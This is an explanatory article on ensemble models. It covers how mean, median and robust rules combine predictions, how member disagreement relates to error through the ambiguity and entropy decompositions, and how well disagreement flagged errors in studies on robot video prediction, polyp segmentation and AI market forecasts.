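# Disagreement among ensemble members as a sign of unreliable predictions, and when the median beats the average

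## What are ensembles, disagreement and aggregation rules?

An ensemble is a set of models that predict the same thing, or one model run several times on the same input. Each model or run is a member. The members' disagreement, or spread, is how far their predictions differ on one input. The aggregation rule is the method that turns those predictions into a single answer. Weather forecasters, climate scientists and economists have long used ensembles, and public health agencies and AI developers now use them too.

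Suppose five models forecast how many patients a hospital will admit tomorrow, and they predict 10, 11, 12, 13 and 54. The mean is 20. The median, which is the middle value when the predictions are sorted, is 12. The fifth model is an outlier member: its prediction is far from the others, but it may or may not be wrong. If 14 patients are admitted, the median misses by 2 and the mean by 6. If 40 are admitted, perhaps because of a nearby outbreak that only the fifth model had data on, the median misses by 28 and the mean by 20. The two rules do equally well at 16, and the mean is closer for any higher number.

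Even if the spread of these five predictions is a reason to distrust the combined answer, it does not show which rule gives the better answer, because the spread is the same whether 14 patients arrive or 40. To choose between the rules, one needs some idea of how often the outlying prediction is right.

### Why combine models

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of combining forecasts to Francis Galton, who visited an ox-weighing competition in 1906. The average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the ox's true weight. The median guess was within nine pounds of it, and Galton argued for using the median. Later work has not settled which is better. Of the comparisons the review lists, one found no significant difference between the mean and the median, one favoured the mean, and one favoured the median.

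Combining forecasts helps when their errors cancel. If one forecast is too high and another too low, their average is closer to the truth than the worse of the two, and often closer than both. Wang and colleagues point out that errors cancel less often than one would like, because forecasters tend to use similar methods on overlapping data.

On any input, the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average of the members' squared errors. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) restates this guarantee from work of the 1990s. In the hospital example with 14 patients, the mean has a squared error of 36, against an average of 326 for the members. But nearly all of the 326 comes from the fifth model, and each of the other four was closer to 14 than the mean was. The guarantee does not ensure that the mean beats the best member, and it does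 not carry over to the median.

Nobody knows beforehand which member will be best. *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) makes this practical case for ensembles. An ensemble of outbreak models does not always beat the best single model, but it is usually steadier. The research cited there suggests using at least three models, with smaller gains from each one after that. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar case for language models, of which the Hugging Face library then held more than 182,000. A user can put the same query to several models and draw on their different strengths, instead of trusting whichever one tops a public ranking.

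### How members come to differ

The members of an ensemble must differ, because identical copies of a model would all give the same answer. The easiest way to make them differ is to change the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several copies of a neural network, by default five, on the same data. They found that giving each copy different starting weights and a different order of examples was enough for good results.

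The same method works for language models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained small models (300 million parameters each) that differed only in their random seed. An ensemble of three predicted unseen text better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained on the same limited data. Varying only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, gave most of the benefit.

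Ensemble members can also differ in their training data. In bagging, each member trains on its own random sample of N items, drawn with replacement from the full set of N, so some items appear more than once and others never. The chance that a given item appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is about 63% for large N. Bagging suits decision trees, but it made the neural networks of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues worse, probably because each network trained on less of the data. In boosting, the members train one after another, and each new member focuses on the cases that earlier ones got wrong.

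Bigger changes to how models are built or trained usually make their predictions differ more. *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 20 ways of varying models that classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. The measure of difference between two models was the share of cases that exactly one of them got right. New random seeds produced the smallest differences, followed in increasing order by changes to training settings (such as the number of passes through the data), changes to the architecture, and changes to the training data.

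In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 261 models to predict brain activity in people watching films. Models built on a different pretrained network or with a different output stage made noticeably different errors from the rest, but models with a different seed or subset of the training data did not.

This is probably because it matters how the data is split. When Deng and colleagues split the nodes of one photo-sharing network at random between two models, exactly one model was right in 11% of cases. When they split the nodes by how many of their neighbours shared their label, the figure was 43%, but that method requires knowing the true labels. In the brain study, though, the models that differed most from the others tended to be less accurate on their own.

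A single language model can also form an ensemble, because it normally picks each next word partly at random, so its reasoning can lead to different answers on different runs. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew 40 answers to each question and kept the most common one. With Google's PaLM, a large model at the time, this raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Current models hardly need help with such problems, but the method is still one of the simplest ways to form an ensemble.

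Repeated runs share the model's biases, however, and varying the prompt can reduce their effect a little. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares twelve different prompts for checking a proof with the best single prompt run twelve times. Although the repeated prompt had the advantage of a voting threshold chosen after the fact, the varied prompts were more accurate and their verdicts changed less from one round to the next.

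Evidence suggests that using models from different companies adds only a little more diversity than running one model repeatedly. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, asked sixteen language models from ten families to interpret fifteen invented psychotherapy cases. They then computed an effective number of distinct answers, which would be 1 if all the texts were alike and 16 if they had nothing in common. It was 1.69 for the sixteen models and 1.43 for repeated runs of one model. Every model had to follow the same layout and write roughly the same length, which may explain some of the similarity.

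Models also tend to make the same mistakes on exam questions with definite answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. This is shared error, the part that all members have in common, and averaging over more members does not remove it.

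### Rules for combining predictions

Write the members' predictions as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The mean is

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

A weighted mean gives some members more influence than others, with weights that add up to 1. The other simple rules limit the influence of extreme predictions. The table shows the result of each rule for the hospital forecasts, and then for the same forecasts with the fourth changed from 13 to 16.

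| Rule | How it works | 10, 11, 12, 13, 54 | 10, 11, 12, 16, 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add up the predictions and divide by their number | 20 | 20.6 |
| Median | Take the middle value, or the average of the middle two if n is even | 12 | 12 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | Drop the lowest and highest fifth, then average the rest | 12 | 13 |
| Winsorized mean, 20% at each end | Replace the lowest and highest fifth with the nearest remaining value, then average all | 12 | 13.2 |

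In the original example the last three rules all give 12, but only because 11, 12 and 13 are evenly spaced. They give different results for the second set of forecasts. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest predictions, whereas the winsorized mean replaces them with 11 and 16. Trimming as many values as possible gives the median.

If the fifth model had a fault and predicted 5,400 instead of 54, the mean of the original forecasts would jump to 1,089, while the other three rules would still give 12. A rule's breakdown point is the share of members that must go wrong before its result can move without limit, and the mean has the lowest possible breakdown point.

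When the members choose among labels instead of predicting numbers, the usual rule is the majority vote. If V(c) is the number of members that choose label c, the ensemble's answer is the label with the largest V(c). With three or more labels, the winner may get fewer than half the votes.

On a yes/no question, taking the median is the same as taking a majority vote. Suppose yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and three of five members vote yes. In order, the votes are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the middle one is 1. With any odd number of members, the majority fills more than half of the ordered list, so it always includes the middle vote. With an even number, a tie gives a median of ½, which is no decision. The votes can also be averaged. The mean in this example is 0.6, the share of members that voted yes, so it shows the size of the majority as well as which side won.

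### Measures of disagreement

For numerical predictions the usual measure is the standard deviation, as *Self-Error Adjustment* (2025) notes in its discussion of ensembles:

SD = √[ ((x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²) / n ].

For the hospital forecasts, the squared distances from the mean are 100, 81, 64, 49 and 1,156. Their sum is 1,450, and dividing by five gives 290. The square root of 290 is about 17, which is the standard deviation. (Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n, which gives about 19.) The same formula works when each member gives a probability. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes an ensemble of neural networks that separate real astronomical events from false detections. The ensemble's answer is the mean of the networks' probabilities, and the measure of disagreement is their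 standard deviation.

The range is even simpler. It is the highest prediction minus the lowest, here 54 − 10 = 44, so it depends only on those two members.

The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of the members' distances from the median:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|.

The hospital forecasts differ from their median of 12 by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 42, so the MAD is 1, while the standard deviation is 17. The fifth model alone contributes about 80% of the squared distances in the standard deviation, which would be 1.1 without it. The MAD measures how closely most members agree and is barely affected by a single outlier. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. A warning that should go off whenever any one member gives an unusual forecast cannot rely on the MAD.

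Labels have no distances between them, so measures of disagreement count votes instead. The simplest is the share of dissenting votes,

1 − (largest V(c)) / n.

If four of five members agree, it is 0.2. This measure ignores how the dissenters vote among themselves, which vote entropy takes into account. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, define it, for n members and k possible labels, as

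D = −[ Σ (V(c)/n) · log(V(c)/n) ] / log(min(n, k)),

where the sum runs over the labels that received at least one vote. It is 0 when all members agree. It reaches 1 only when the votes split exactly equally among all k labels or, if there are fewer members than labels, when every member chooses a different one. With three possible labels, a vote of 3–2–0 and a vote of 3–1–1 have the same share of dissent, 0.4, but their vote entropies are about 0.61 and 0.86. Some texts, among them *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), leave out the division by log(min(n, k)). That is harmless within one ensemble, but it makes values hard to compare between ensembles of different sizes.

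Argamon-Engelson and Dagan used vote entropy to decide which examples were worth paying a person to label, and they illustrate it with coloured coins. Four models estimate the chance that a red coin lands heads at 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. All four predict heads, so the vote entropy is 0. For a blue coin, the estimates are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55. Two models predict tails and two predict heads, so the vote entropy is 1, its maximum, although the standard deviation of the estimates is only 0.05, compared with 0.025 for the red coin. Vote entropy depends only on which label each model predicts, so a small difference that crosses the boundary between two labels counts as much as a large one. This limits its use as a warning, because models can agree on an unreliable prediction. All four predict heads for the red coin, but by their own estimates that prediction will be wrong at least 40% of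 the time.

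## What does disagreement measure, and what can it not see?

When the members of an ensemble predict a number, an exact relation links their disagreement to the error of their mean. This relation is now called the ambiguity decomposition. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived it for neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, but it holds for predictions from any source. They measured disagreement by the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and called it the ensemble's ambiguity.

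### The ambiguity decomposition

Let y be the true value. The error of member i is its distance from the mean plus the error of the mean:

xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − y)² = (xᵢ − x̄)² + 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − y) + (x̄ − y)².

Now average over the members. The middle term vanishes, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(x̄ − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

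The squared error of the mean forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. In the hospital example, if 14 patients arrive, the mean's squared error is 326 − 290 = 36. If 40 arrive instead, the members' average squared error rises to 690, the variance is still 290, and the mean's squared error is 400.

The variance does not depend on y, so we can compute it before we know the outcome. Because the left-hand side cannot be negative, the members' average squared error is always at least as large as their variance. However many patients arrive tomorrow, the five forecasts will have an average squared error of at least 290. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a large variance guarantees a large average error, but a small variance does not guarantee a small one. The guarantee applies to the members and not to their mean, which will have zero error if exactly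 20 patients arrive.

The relation depends on squaring the errors. *Combining Predictors* proves that only one family of error measures splits in this way, and it does not include the absolute error, which suits the median. If the true number of patients is 14, the members miss by 10 on average and the median misses by 2. If the true number is 40, the members miss by 25.6 on average and the median misses by 28. The median therefore does better than the average member in the first case and worse in the second. Because the predictions are the same in both, no measure of their spread can explain the difference.

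### Why disagreement can be both good and bad

The minus sign in front of the variance means that, among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, more disagreement gives a lower ensemble error. Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that the members should disagree as much as possible, provided they do not become less accurate individually. This is consistent with using spread as a warning, which involves comparing inputs for a single ensemble rather than comparing different ensembles.

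Suppose that on an ordinary day the hospital forecasts have an average squared error of 10 and a variance of 6, so the squared error of their mean is 10 − 6 = 4. During a heatwave the average squared error is 100 and the variance is 60, so the mean's squared error is 40. Both the variance and the mean's squared error are ten times larger because every model is less accurate during heatwaves. But if the variance during the heatwave had been 90 and the average squared error still 100, the mean's squared error would have been only 10.

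Krogh and Vedelsby saw the same pattern when they trained five networks to imitate a square wave, a function that jumps between two values. Across inputs, disagreement and error were strongly but not perfectly correlated. We would expect this because networks that learn from similar examples fit those examples closely, so disagreement and error are both small near the examples and can both grow further away. In a second experiment, Krogh and Vedelsby started with a single training example and repeatedly added whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed about most. The networks ended up with clearly smaller errors than when new examples were chosen at random.

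Disagreement no longer correlates with error when the members are wrong in the same way. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a strongly biased ensemble has a small variance, because its members have learned very similar functions and agree even on inputs unlike their training data.

### Shared and member-specific error

The error of member i is c + uᵢ, where c is the error shared by all members and uᵢ is the error specific to that member. Two members' predictions therefore differ by uᵢ − uⱼ, which doesn't depend on c. The standard deviation, the range and the median absolute deviation depend only on such differences, so none of them changes with c. The mean averages the member-specific errors but keeps all of c. The median also keeps all of c, so a shared error of 10 makes both the mean and the median 10 higher than they would otherwise be.

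Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how large each effect is for panels of AI judges, which are models that score other models' answers. Suppose that the errors average zero, that each of the J members has error variance s², and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Then

variance of the mean's error = s² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

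expected disagreement = s² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

with disagreement again measured as a variance. To get the first formula, write the mean's error as the sum of J errors divided by J, and square it. That gives J squared terms, each worth s² on average, and J(J − 1) cross terms, each worth ρs², all divided by J². The second formula then follows from the ambiguity decomposition, because the members' average squared error is s² and the two quantities must add up to it.

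A third formula gives the effective number of members, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). This is how many members with unrelated errors would give an equally accurate mean. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for samples in which the respondents resemble each other. For five members with s = 1, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members |
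|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As the correlation rises, the mean becomes less accurate and the members agree more, so someone who compared these three ensembles by their spread would trust the least accurate one most.

Disagreement may be more useful for comparing inputs within one ensemble. If ρ is the same on every input and only s² changes, the mean's expected squared error is a fixed multiple of the disagreement, so disagreement is a good guide to which inputs are risky. The multiple is 0.25 for ρ = 0, 1.5 for ρ = 0.5 and 11.5 for ρ = 0.9, so converting disagreement into an expected error requires an estimate of ρ. Disagreement therefore works as a warning where hard inputs make the members' errors larger without making them more correlated.

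Adding members has a limited benefit because the variance of the mean's error never falls below ρs². If the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, a hundred members reduce the variance about as much as two independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models (models trained to score answers) was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, even though it included three model families. However, they measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes may have made the panel's errors look more alike than they were.

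Disagreement can also come from harmless differences in how high judges tend to score. If one judge scores every answer to a certain question two points higher than the other judges do, the spread goes up, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. Afrin and Shihab's full formula has a separate term for this kind of offset.

Which errors the members share depends on how they came to differ. Members that differ only in their random seed learn from the same data, so they share any error caused by chance features of that data set. To measure what such an ensemble misses, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, generated 20 separate data sets from an artificial problem and trained ten networks on each. The predictions varied more across all 200 networks than within a ten-member ensemble trained on one data set. Bagging also varies the data, so it should capture some of the missing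 variation, but in their experiments it too fell short of the full variation.

Members can even lose the differences they started with. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, studied ensembles of 100 members that shared every layer except the last. In some runs, long training made the members converge to effectively a single model. Their disagreement fell to almost zero, but that was not evidence that the model was right.

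### Why the members' predictions cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error cannot be estimated from a record of predictions, however long, without outside information or further assumptions.

Disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose three judges give essay A the scores 7, 8 and 9, and essay B the scores 5, 6 and 7. Perhaps A deserves 8 and B deserves 6, and the judges' errors on each essay are −1, 0 and +1. Or perhaps both essays deserve 7, but all three judges like long essays, so each gave A an extra point for its length and took a point from B for being short. Anything calculated from the scores, including the disagreement, is the same in both cases, even though in the second the shared error makes A win what should be a tie.

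The general proof writes each score as the answer's quality plus the judge's error, rᵢ = q + eᵢ. If we add to q any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero, and subtract h from every eᵢ, all the scores stay the same but the shared error changes by −h. Since h can follow any such pattern, adding more judges or answers does not help separate quality from shared error.

One way around the limit is to assume something about the form of the shared error, but the result is then only as good as the assumption. The other is to compare the predictions with an outside reference. This is easy for the hospital, because the true number of admissions is known a day later. For AI judges there is often no true score, so researchers tend to use a stronger model's score instead.

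Afrin and Shihab show that measuring error against a single stand-in for the true value can be misleading. If the stand-in's errors have variance τ² and are unrelated to the judges' errors, they add τ² to the measured variance of the panel's error but don't change the judges' disagreement. More shared error among the judges would have exactly the same effect, because a mistake in the stand-in shifts every judge's measured error by the same amount.

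Two yardsticks with unrelated errors solve this problem. For each answer, the method multiplies the panel's error measured against one yardstick by its error measured against the other. Averaging these products over many answers estimates the variance of the panel's error, because the yardsticks' own errors cancel. In a simulation with four judges, the true variance was 0.625. A single yardstick with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such yardsticks gave 0.623.

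In practice, a yardstick may itself be a poor measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 between their scores on school mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended requests, where at least one of the two was probably a poor measure. A yardstick may also share errors with the panel, for example if both learned from similar data. The comparison then doesn't reveal those errors, and the panel looks better than it is.

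True answers avoid these problems, but a guarantee requires many such answers. On the mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, Afrin and Shihab calculated an upper limit for the variance of the panel's error from 80 pairs of answers. The typical estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. They estimated that a useful limit would need roughly 100,000 pairs. A rough estimate without a guarantee would need far fewer. Jiménez and colleagues recommend at least checking for bias on data kept out of training and treating the ensemble's spread as a lower bound on the model's epistemic uncertainty.

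### The entropy split for classifiers

Members that choose among labels often give a probability for each one. The usual measure of how uncertain such a prediction is, is its entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p(c) · log p(c),

where the sum runs over the labels. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A certain prediction has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. As Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) explain in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, the entropy of the averaged probabilities splits into two parts:

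H(average prediction) = average of H(each member's prediction) + mutual information.

The mutual information is how much uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if one knew which member to believe. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more.

Suppose two members each give heads a probability of 0.5. Their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it from the members' own uncertainty. If instead one member is certain of heads and the other of tails, the average prediction and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy is now mutual information.

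Vote entropy took its lowest value for the red coin and its highest for the blue coin, but the split gives similar results for both. For the red coin (estimates of 0.55 to 0.60), the total is 0.984 bits and the mutual information is only 0.002. For the blue coin (0.45 to 0.55), the total is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.007. So both predictions are close to 50/50, and the models hardly disagree about either.

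Variances can be split in the same way. For a yes/no question with average probability p̄,

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

For the red coin this is 0.2444 = 0.2438 + 0.0006. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, prefer this version because it has better theoretical properties. They trained one ensemble on the ordinary labels to estimate the disagreement term, and a second on the votes of several medical experts to estimate the other term. On four medical tasks, the combined estimate was up to 50% better than the next best method.

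### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Researchers call the members' average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise in the data, and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty, meaning gaps in what the model has learned. The distinction matters because more data should fill those gaps, but nothing can be done about the noise. Much recent work argues that the two measures don't separate noise from gaps in learning as well as their labels imply.

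Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, objects to defining epistemic uncertainty as reducible uncertainty. In the paper's example, all the training data come from one place, where the labels are coin flips. At a second place the label is always the same, but data from the first place give no clue to what it is. The mutual information for a prediction at the second place is one bit, and it stays there however much data one collects at the first. A single observation at the second place reduces it to zero. A high value may therefore call for different data rather than just more, and one can't tell which from the value alone.

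*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a proof by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information is not at its highest under complete ignorance. For a yes/no question, mutual information is about 0.28 bits if the members' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is 1 bit if half the members are certain of yes and half are certain of no, although the even spread seems closer to knowing nothing.

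Other objections concern how real ensembles behave. In one experiment, Young trained ensembles of eight networks on a noisy version of the two-place problem. The true mutual information stayed at 0.368 nats, but the ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The networks had all learned the correct answer, 50–50, and so agreed with each other. Their prediction had the right total entropy, but the split attributed nearly all of it to noise.

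Young's networks had learned from many examples of the whole problem. When members instead fit one small data set perfectly, the data leave part of each model undetermined, and that part keeps its random starting values. Young shows that in this case, for linear models trained on the same data, doubling the scale of the starting weights doubles the standard deviation of the predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement in such an ensemble therefore partly reflects the scale the developer chose.

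Mutual information also depends on the number and size of the members. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that small ensembles cannot produce every combination of mutual information and average entropy. If there are two labels and five members are all completely certain, their votes must split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the mutual information is either zero or at least 0.72 bits. To get a small value above zero, some member must be a little unsure, which adds to the average entropy. In very confident ensembles, the average entropy is therefore always the larger of the two. Christensen and colleagues also trained image classifiers of increasing size and found that the share of mutual information fell to about 20% in the largest, while adding members raised it. Comparing mutual information between ensembles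 of different sizes, or between small and large models, is therefore risky.

Shared error can also be mistaken for noise in the data. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with networks that predict both a number and how noisy it is. In one region the true function changed rapidly and the data had almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the changes in the same way, so they disagreed little, and their noise estimates included the resulting error. A user who trusted the split between disagreement and noise would have concluded that the region was unpredictable, when a better model could have predicted it well.

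Mutual information is still useful. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges its drawbacks but uses it anyway, citing its success in choosing training examples and in detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. These tasks only require that riskier inputs tend to get higher values, which is much easier to achieve than measuring ignorance correctly.

Even so, the spread may add little to a good combined probability. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) considers yes/no predictions under a strict form of calibration, in which the average probability is right for every pattern of members' predictions. Suppose an ensemble gives an average 70% chance of rain on two kinds of day, and its members nearly agree on one kind but differ widely on the other. With this calibration, it rains on 70% of the days of each kind. The spread still shows how far a typical member is from the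 true frequency, but it does not help to predict rain. For yes/no questions, then, disagreement can add to the warning given by the average probability only if that probability is wrong for some patterns of disagreement.

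## How well does disagreement flag wrong predictions?

A user can flag a prediction as suspect when the spread among ensemble members exceeds a set threshold. Testing this flag requires past cases with known answers, to see whether the members disagreed more on the ones the ensemble got wrong.

### Testing the flag

The simplest test is the rank correlation between disagreement and error. It compares the order of the cases when ranked by disagreement with their order when ranked by the size of the error. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

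When a prediction can only be right or wrong, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect flag scores 1. Suppose an ensemble makes six predictions. The two wrong ones have disagreement scores of 9 and 4, and the four right ones have scores of 6, 3, 2 and 1. The wrong prediction has the higher score in seven of the eight possible pairs of a wrong and a right prediction, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

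Another test plots the error rate against coverage, the share of cases the ensemble still answers after skipping those with the most disagreement. In the example, the error rate is 33% when the ensemble answers all six cases. Skipping the case with the widest spread lowers it to 20%. Skipping the next one, which the ensemble got right, raises it to 25%, and skipping a third lowers it to zero.

Disagreement can have a high AUROC and still produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, and a disagreement threshold flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It flags 40 wrong predictions and 190 right ones, so only about one in six flagged predictions is wrong.

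Even if disagreement predicts errors well, a simpler signal might do so equally well without an ensemble. For example, hospital forecasts may disagree most in flu season and also have their largest errors then, but the date alone would be enough to flag those forecasts. A fair test therefore compares disagreement with the simplest signal available.

Weather services have run ensembles since the early 1990s and check whether forecast errors are larger when the spread is wider, a link they call the spread-skill relation. Even in an ideal ensemble, spread is only a loose guide to the error on any single day, because a wide spread makes a large error possible but not certain. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues later found that ensembles of neural networks were less certain about images unlike their training data, which made disagreement a popular warning sign in machine learning.

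### A robot in a changed world

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested disagreement in a simulation where a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table. They trained three neural networks to predict what the camera would show next. To measure errors in pixels, they used a separate model to read the block's position from each prediction.

For predictions one step ahead under familiar conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56, and disagreement picked out the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. The correlation was still 0.41 among predictions with the same amount of block movement, so it doesn't seem to be due only to large movements being harder to predict.

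A robot that plans ahead has to feed the networks' predictions back into them, and disagreement then became less useful for flagging errors. By the fifteenth step, the rank correlation between disagreement and error had fallen to 0.22. Pooling the steps would have hidden this decline, because errors and disagreement both grow as the robot looks further ahead. In the pooled data, the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

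Disagreement was worst at flagging wrong predictions when the environment changed. When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery, prediction error rose to 2.8 times its usual level, but disagreement fell by 23%. A disagreement threshold that flagged 5% of normal runs flagged only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on how the block moves, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

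The networks had learned to ignore how the block was moving. When the researchers replaced the earlier camera frames with copies of the current one, which removes every sign of motion, the errors hardly changed. All the training data had the same friction, so training did little to teach the networks to detect a change in it. The networks share this error, so no measure of spread can reveal it. Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble would help unless its members used the missing information.

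The experiment covers one task and only three networks, each trained for about 5% as long as the published model they were based on, though that model also ignored the block's motion. Comparing each prediction with what the camera then showed did work as a warning, since the difference between them doubled on the slippery floor. However, this warning comes only after the robot has moved.

### Outlining polyps with a second model

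Disagreement can be measured with only two models. Gupta and Singla (2026), in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, studied a model that outlines polyps in images of the bowel. They trained additional models separately on the same data and used the Dice score to measure how much each one's outline overlapped with the main model's. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. They counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score against an expert's outline was below 0.5.

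The test used 1,223 images from four other data sets. Two of the flags in the table need no second model: how round the outline is, and how often the main model finds nothing when the image is slightly altered, for example by blurring.

| Flag | AUROC, all images | AUROC, without empty outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a model of a different design | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| Overlap with a model of the same design | 0.923 | 0.783 |
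| Roundness of the outline | 0.927 | 0.709 |
| Altered copies of the image | 0.905 | 0.621 |

On the full set, agreement with a second model of the same design was no better at flagging failures than the roundness of the outline. Many failures were easy to spot because the main model had outlined nothing in 177 images. With those images excluded, agreement had a clear advantage over the simple signals. However, the figure for the same-design model comes from a slightly different set of images (975 instead of 1,046).

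The scoring rule also helped the flag catch errors. In 130 images, both models of the same design missed the polyp and so agreed on a wrong answer. The flag caught these cases because Gupta and Singla set the overlap to zero whenever an outline was empty. In a real examination, where many images show no polyp, the same rule would flag correct results too. Gupta and Singla also left out 25 images in which the main model and the best second model both found nothing.

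The coverage curve, which uses the second model of the same design, shows a similar pattern. The average Dice score against the expert's outline was 0.731 for all images, 0.861 after removing the fifth of images with the least overlap, and 0.911 after removing half. Images with at least one empty outline made up a fifth of the set, so they probably account for most of the rise from 0.731 to 0.861.

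Another model, MedSAM, had a very different design but an AUROC of only 0.863. It needs an input marking the region to outline, and the researchers used a box drawn around the main model's outline, so MedSAM's result depended on the one it was supposed to check.

### Unreliable forecasts or difficult ones?

Disagreement can predict errors simply because some things are hard for anyone to predict. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) examined this possibility with seven AI advisers that forecast price changes in shares, currencies, commodities and cryptocurrencies over about three months. All seven were versions of Google's Gemini with different instructions, such as to look for accounting risks or to reason from economic cycles. Three of them ran in two modes, and the study first averaged the forecasts from each adviser's two modes.

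The combined forecast was the mean of the seven forecasts, and disagreement was their standard deviation. Ramdowar compared forecasts for 232 assets, issued in four batches between April and July 2026, with what later happened, giving 928 outcomes. The table divides these outcomes into quarters by disagreement. Errors are average absolute errors in percentage points, and the last column shows the size of price change expected from each asset's past volatility.

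| Disagreement | Error of the advisers' mean | Error of a no-change forecast | Change suggested by past volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | 14.31 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 | 16.91 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 | 21.21 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | 30.03 |

The advisers' error doubled from the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement to the quarter with the most, but the error of a forecast that every price would stay the same rose just as much. The advisers disagreed most about volatile assets, which were harder to predict by any method, so the doubling is not strong support for using disagreement to flag wrong predictions.

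Past volatility was also a better filter than disagreement. Keeping only the quarter of assets with the lowest volatility over the previous 60 trading days gave an average error of 7.97 points, compared with 10.31 for the quarter with the least disagreement. However, this advantage depended on the period and almost vanished when the first batch was excluded. In a regression that included volatility and recent price trends, disagreement was no longer clearly related to error.

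Dividing disagreement by volatility made it worse at flagging wrong predictions. The quarter of predictions with the lowest ratios had an average error of 18.45 points, above the overall average of 15.15, because the most volatile assets tend to have low ratios.

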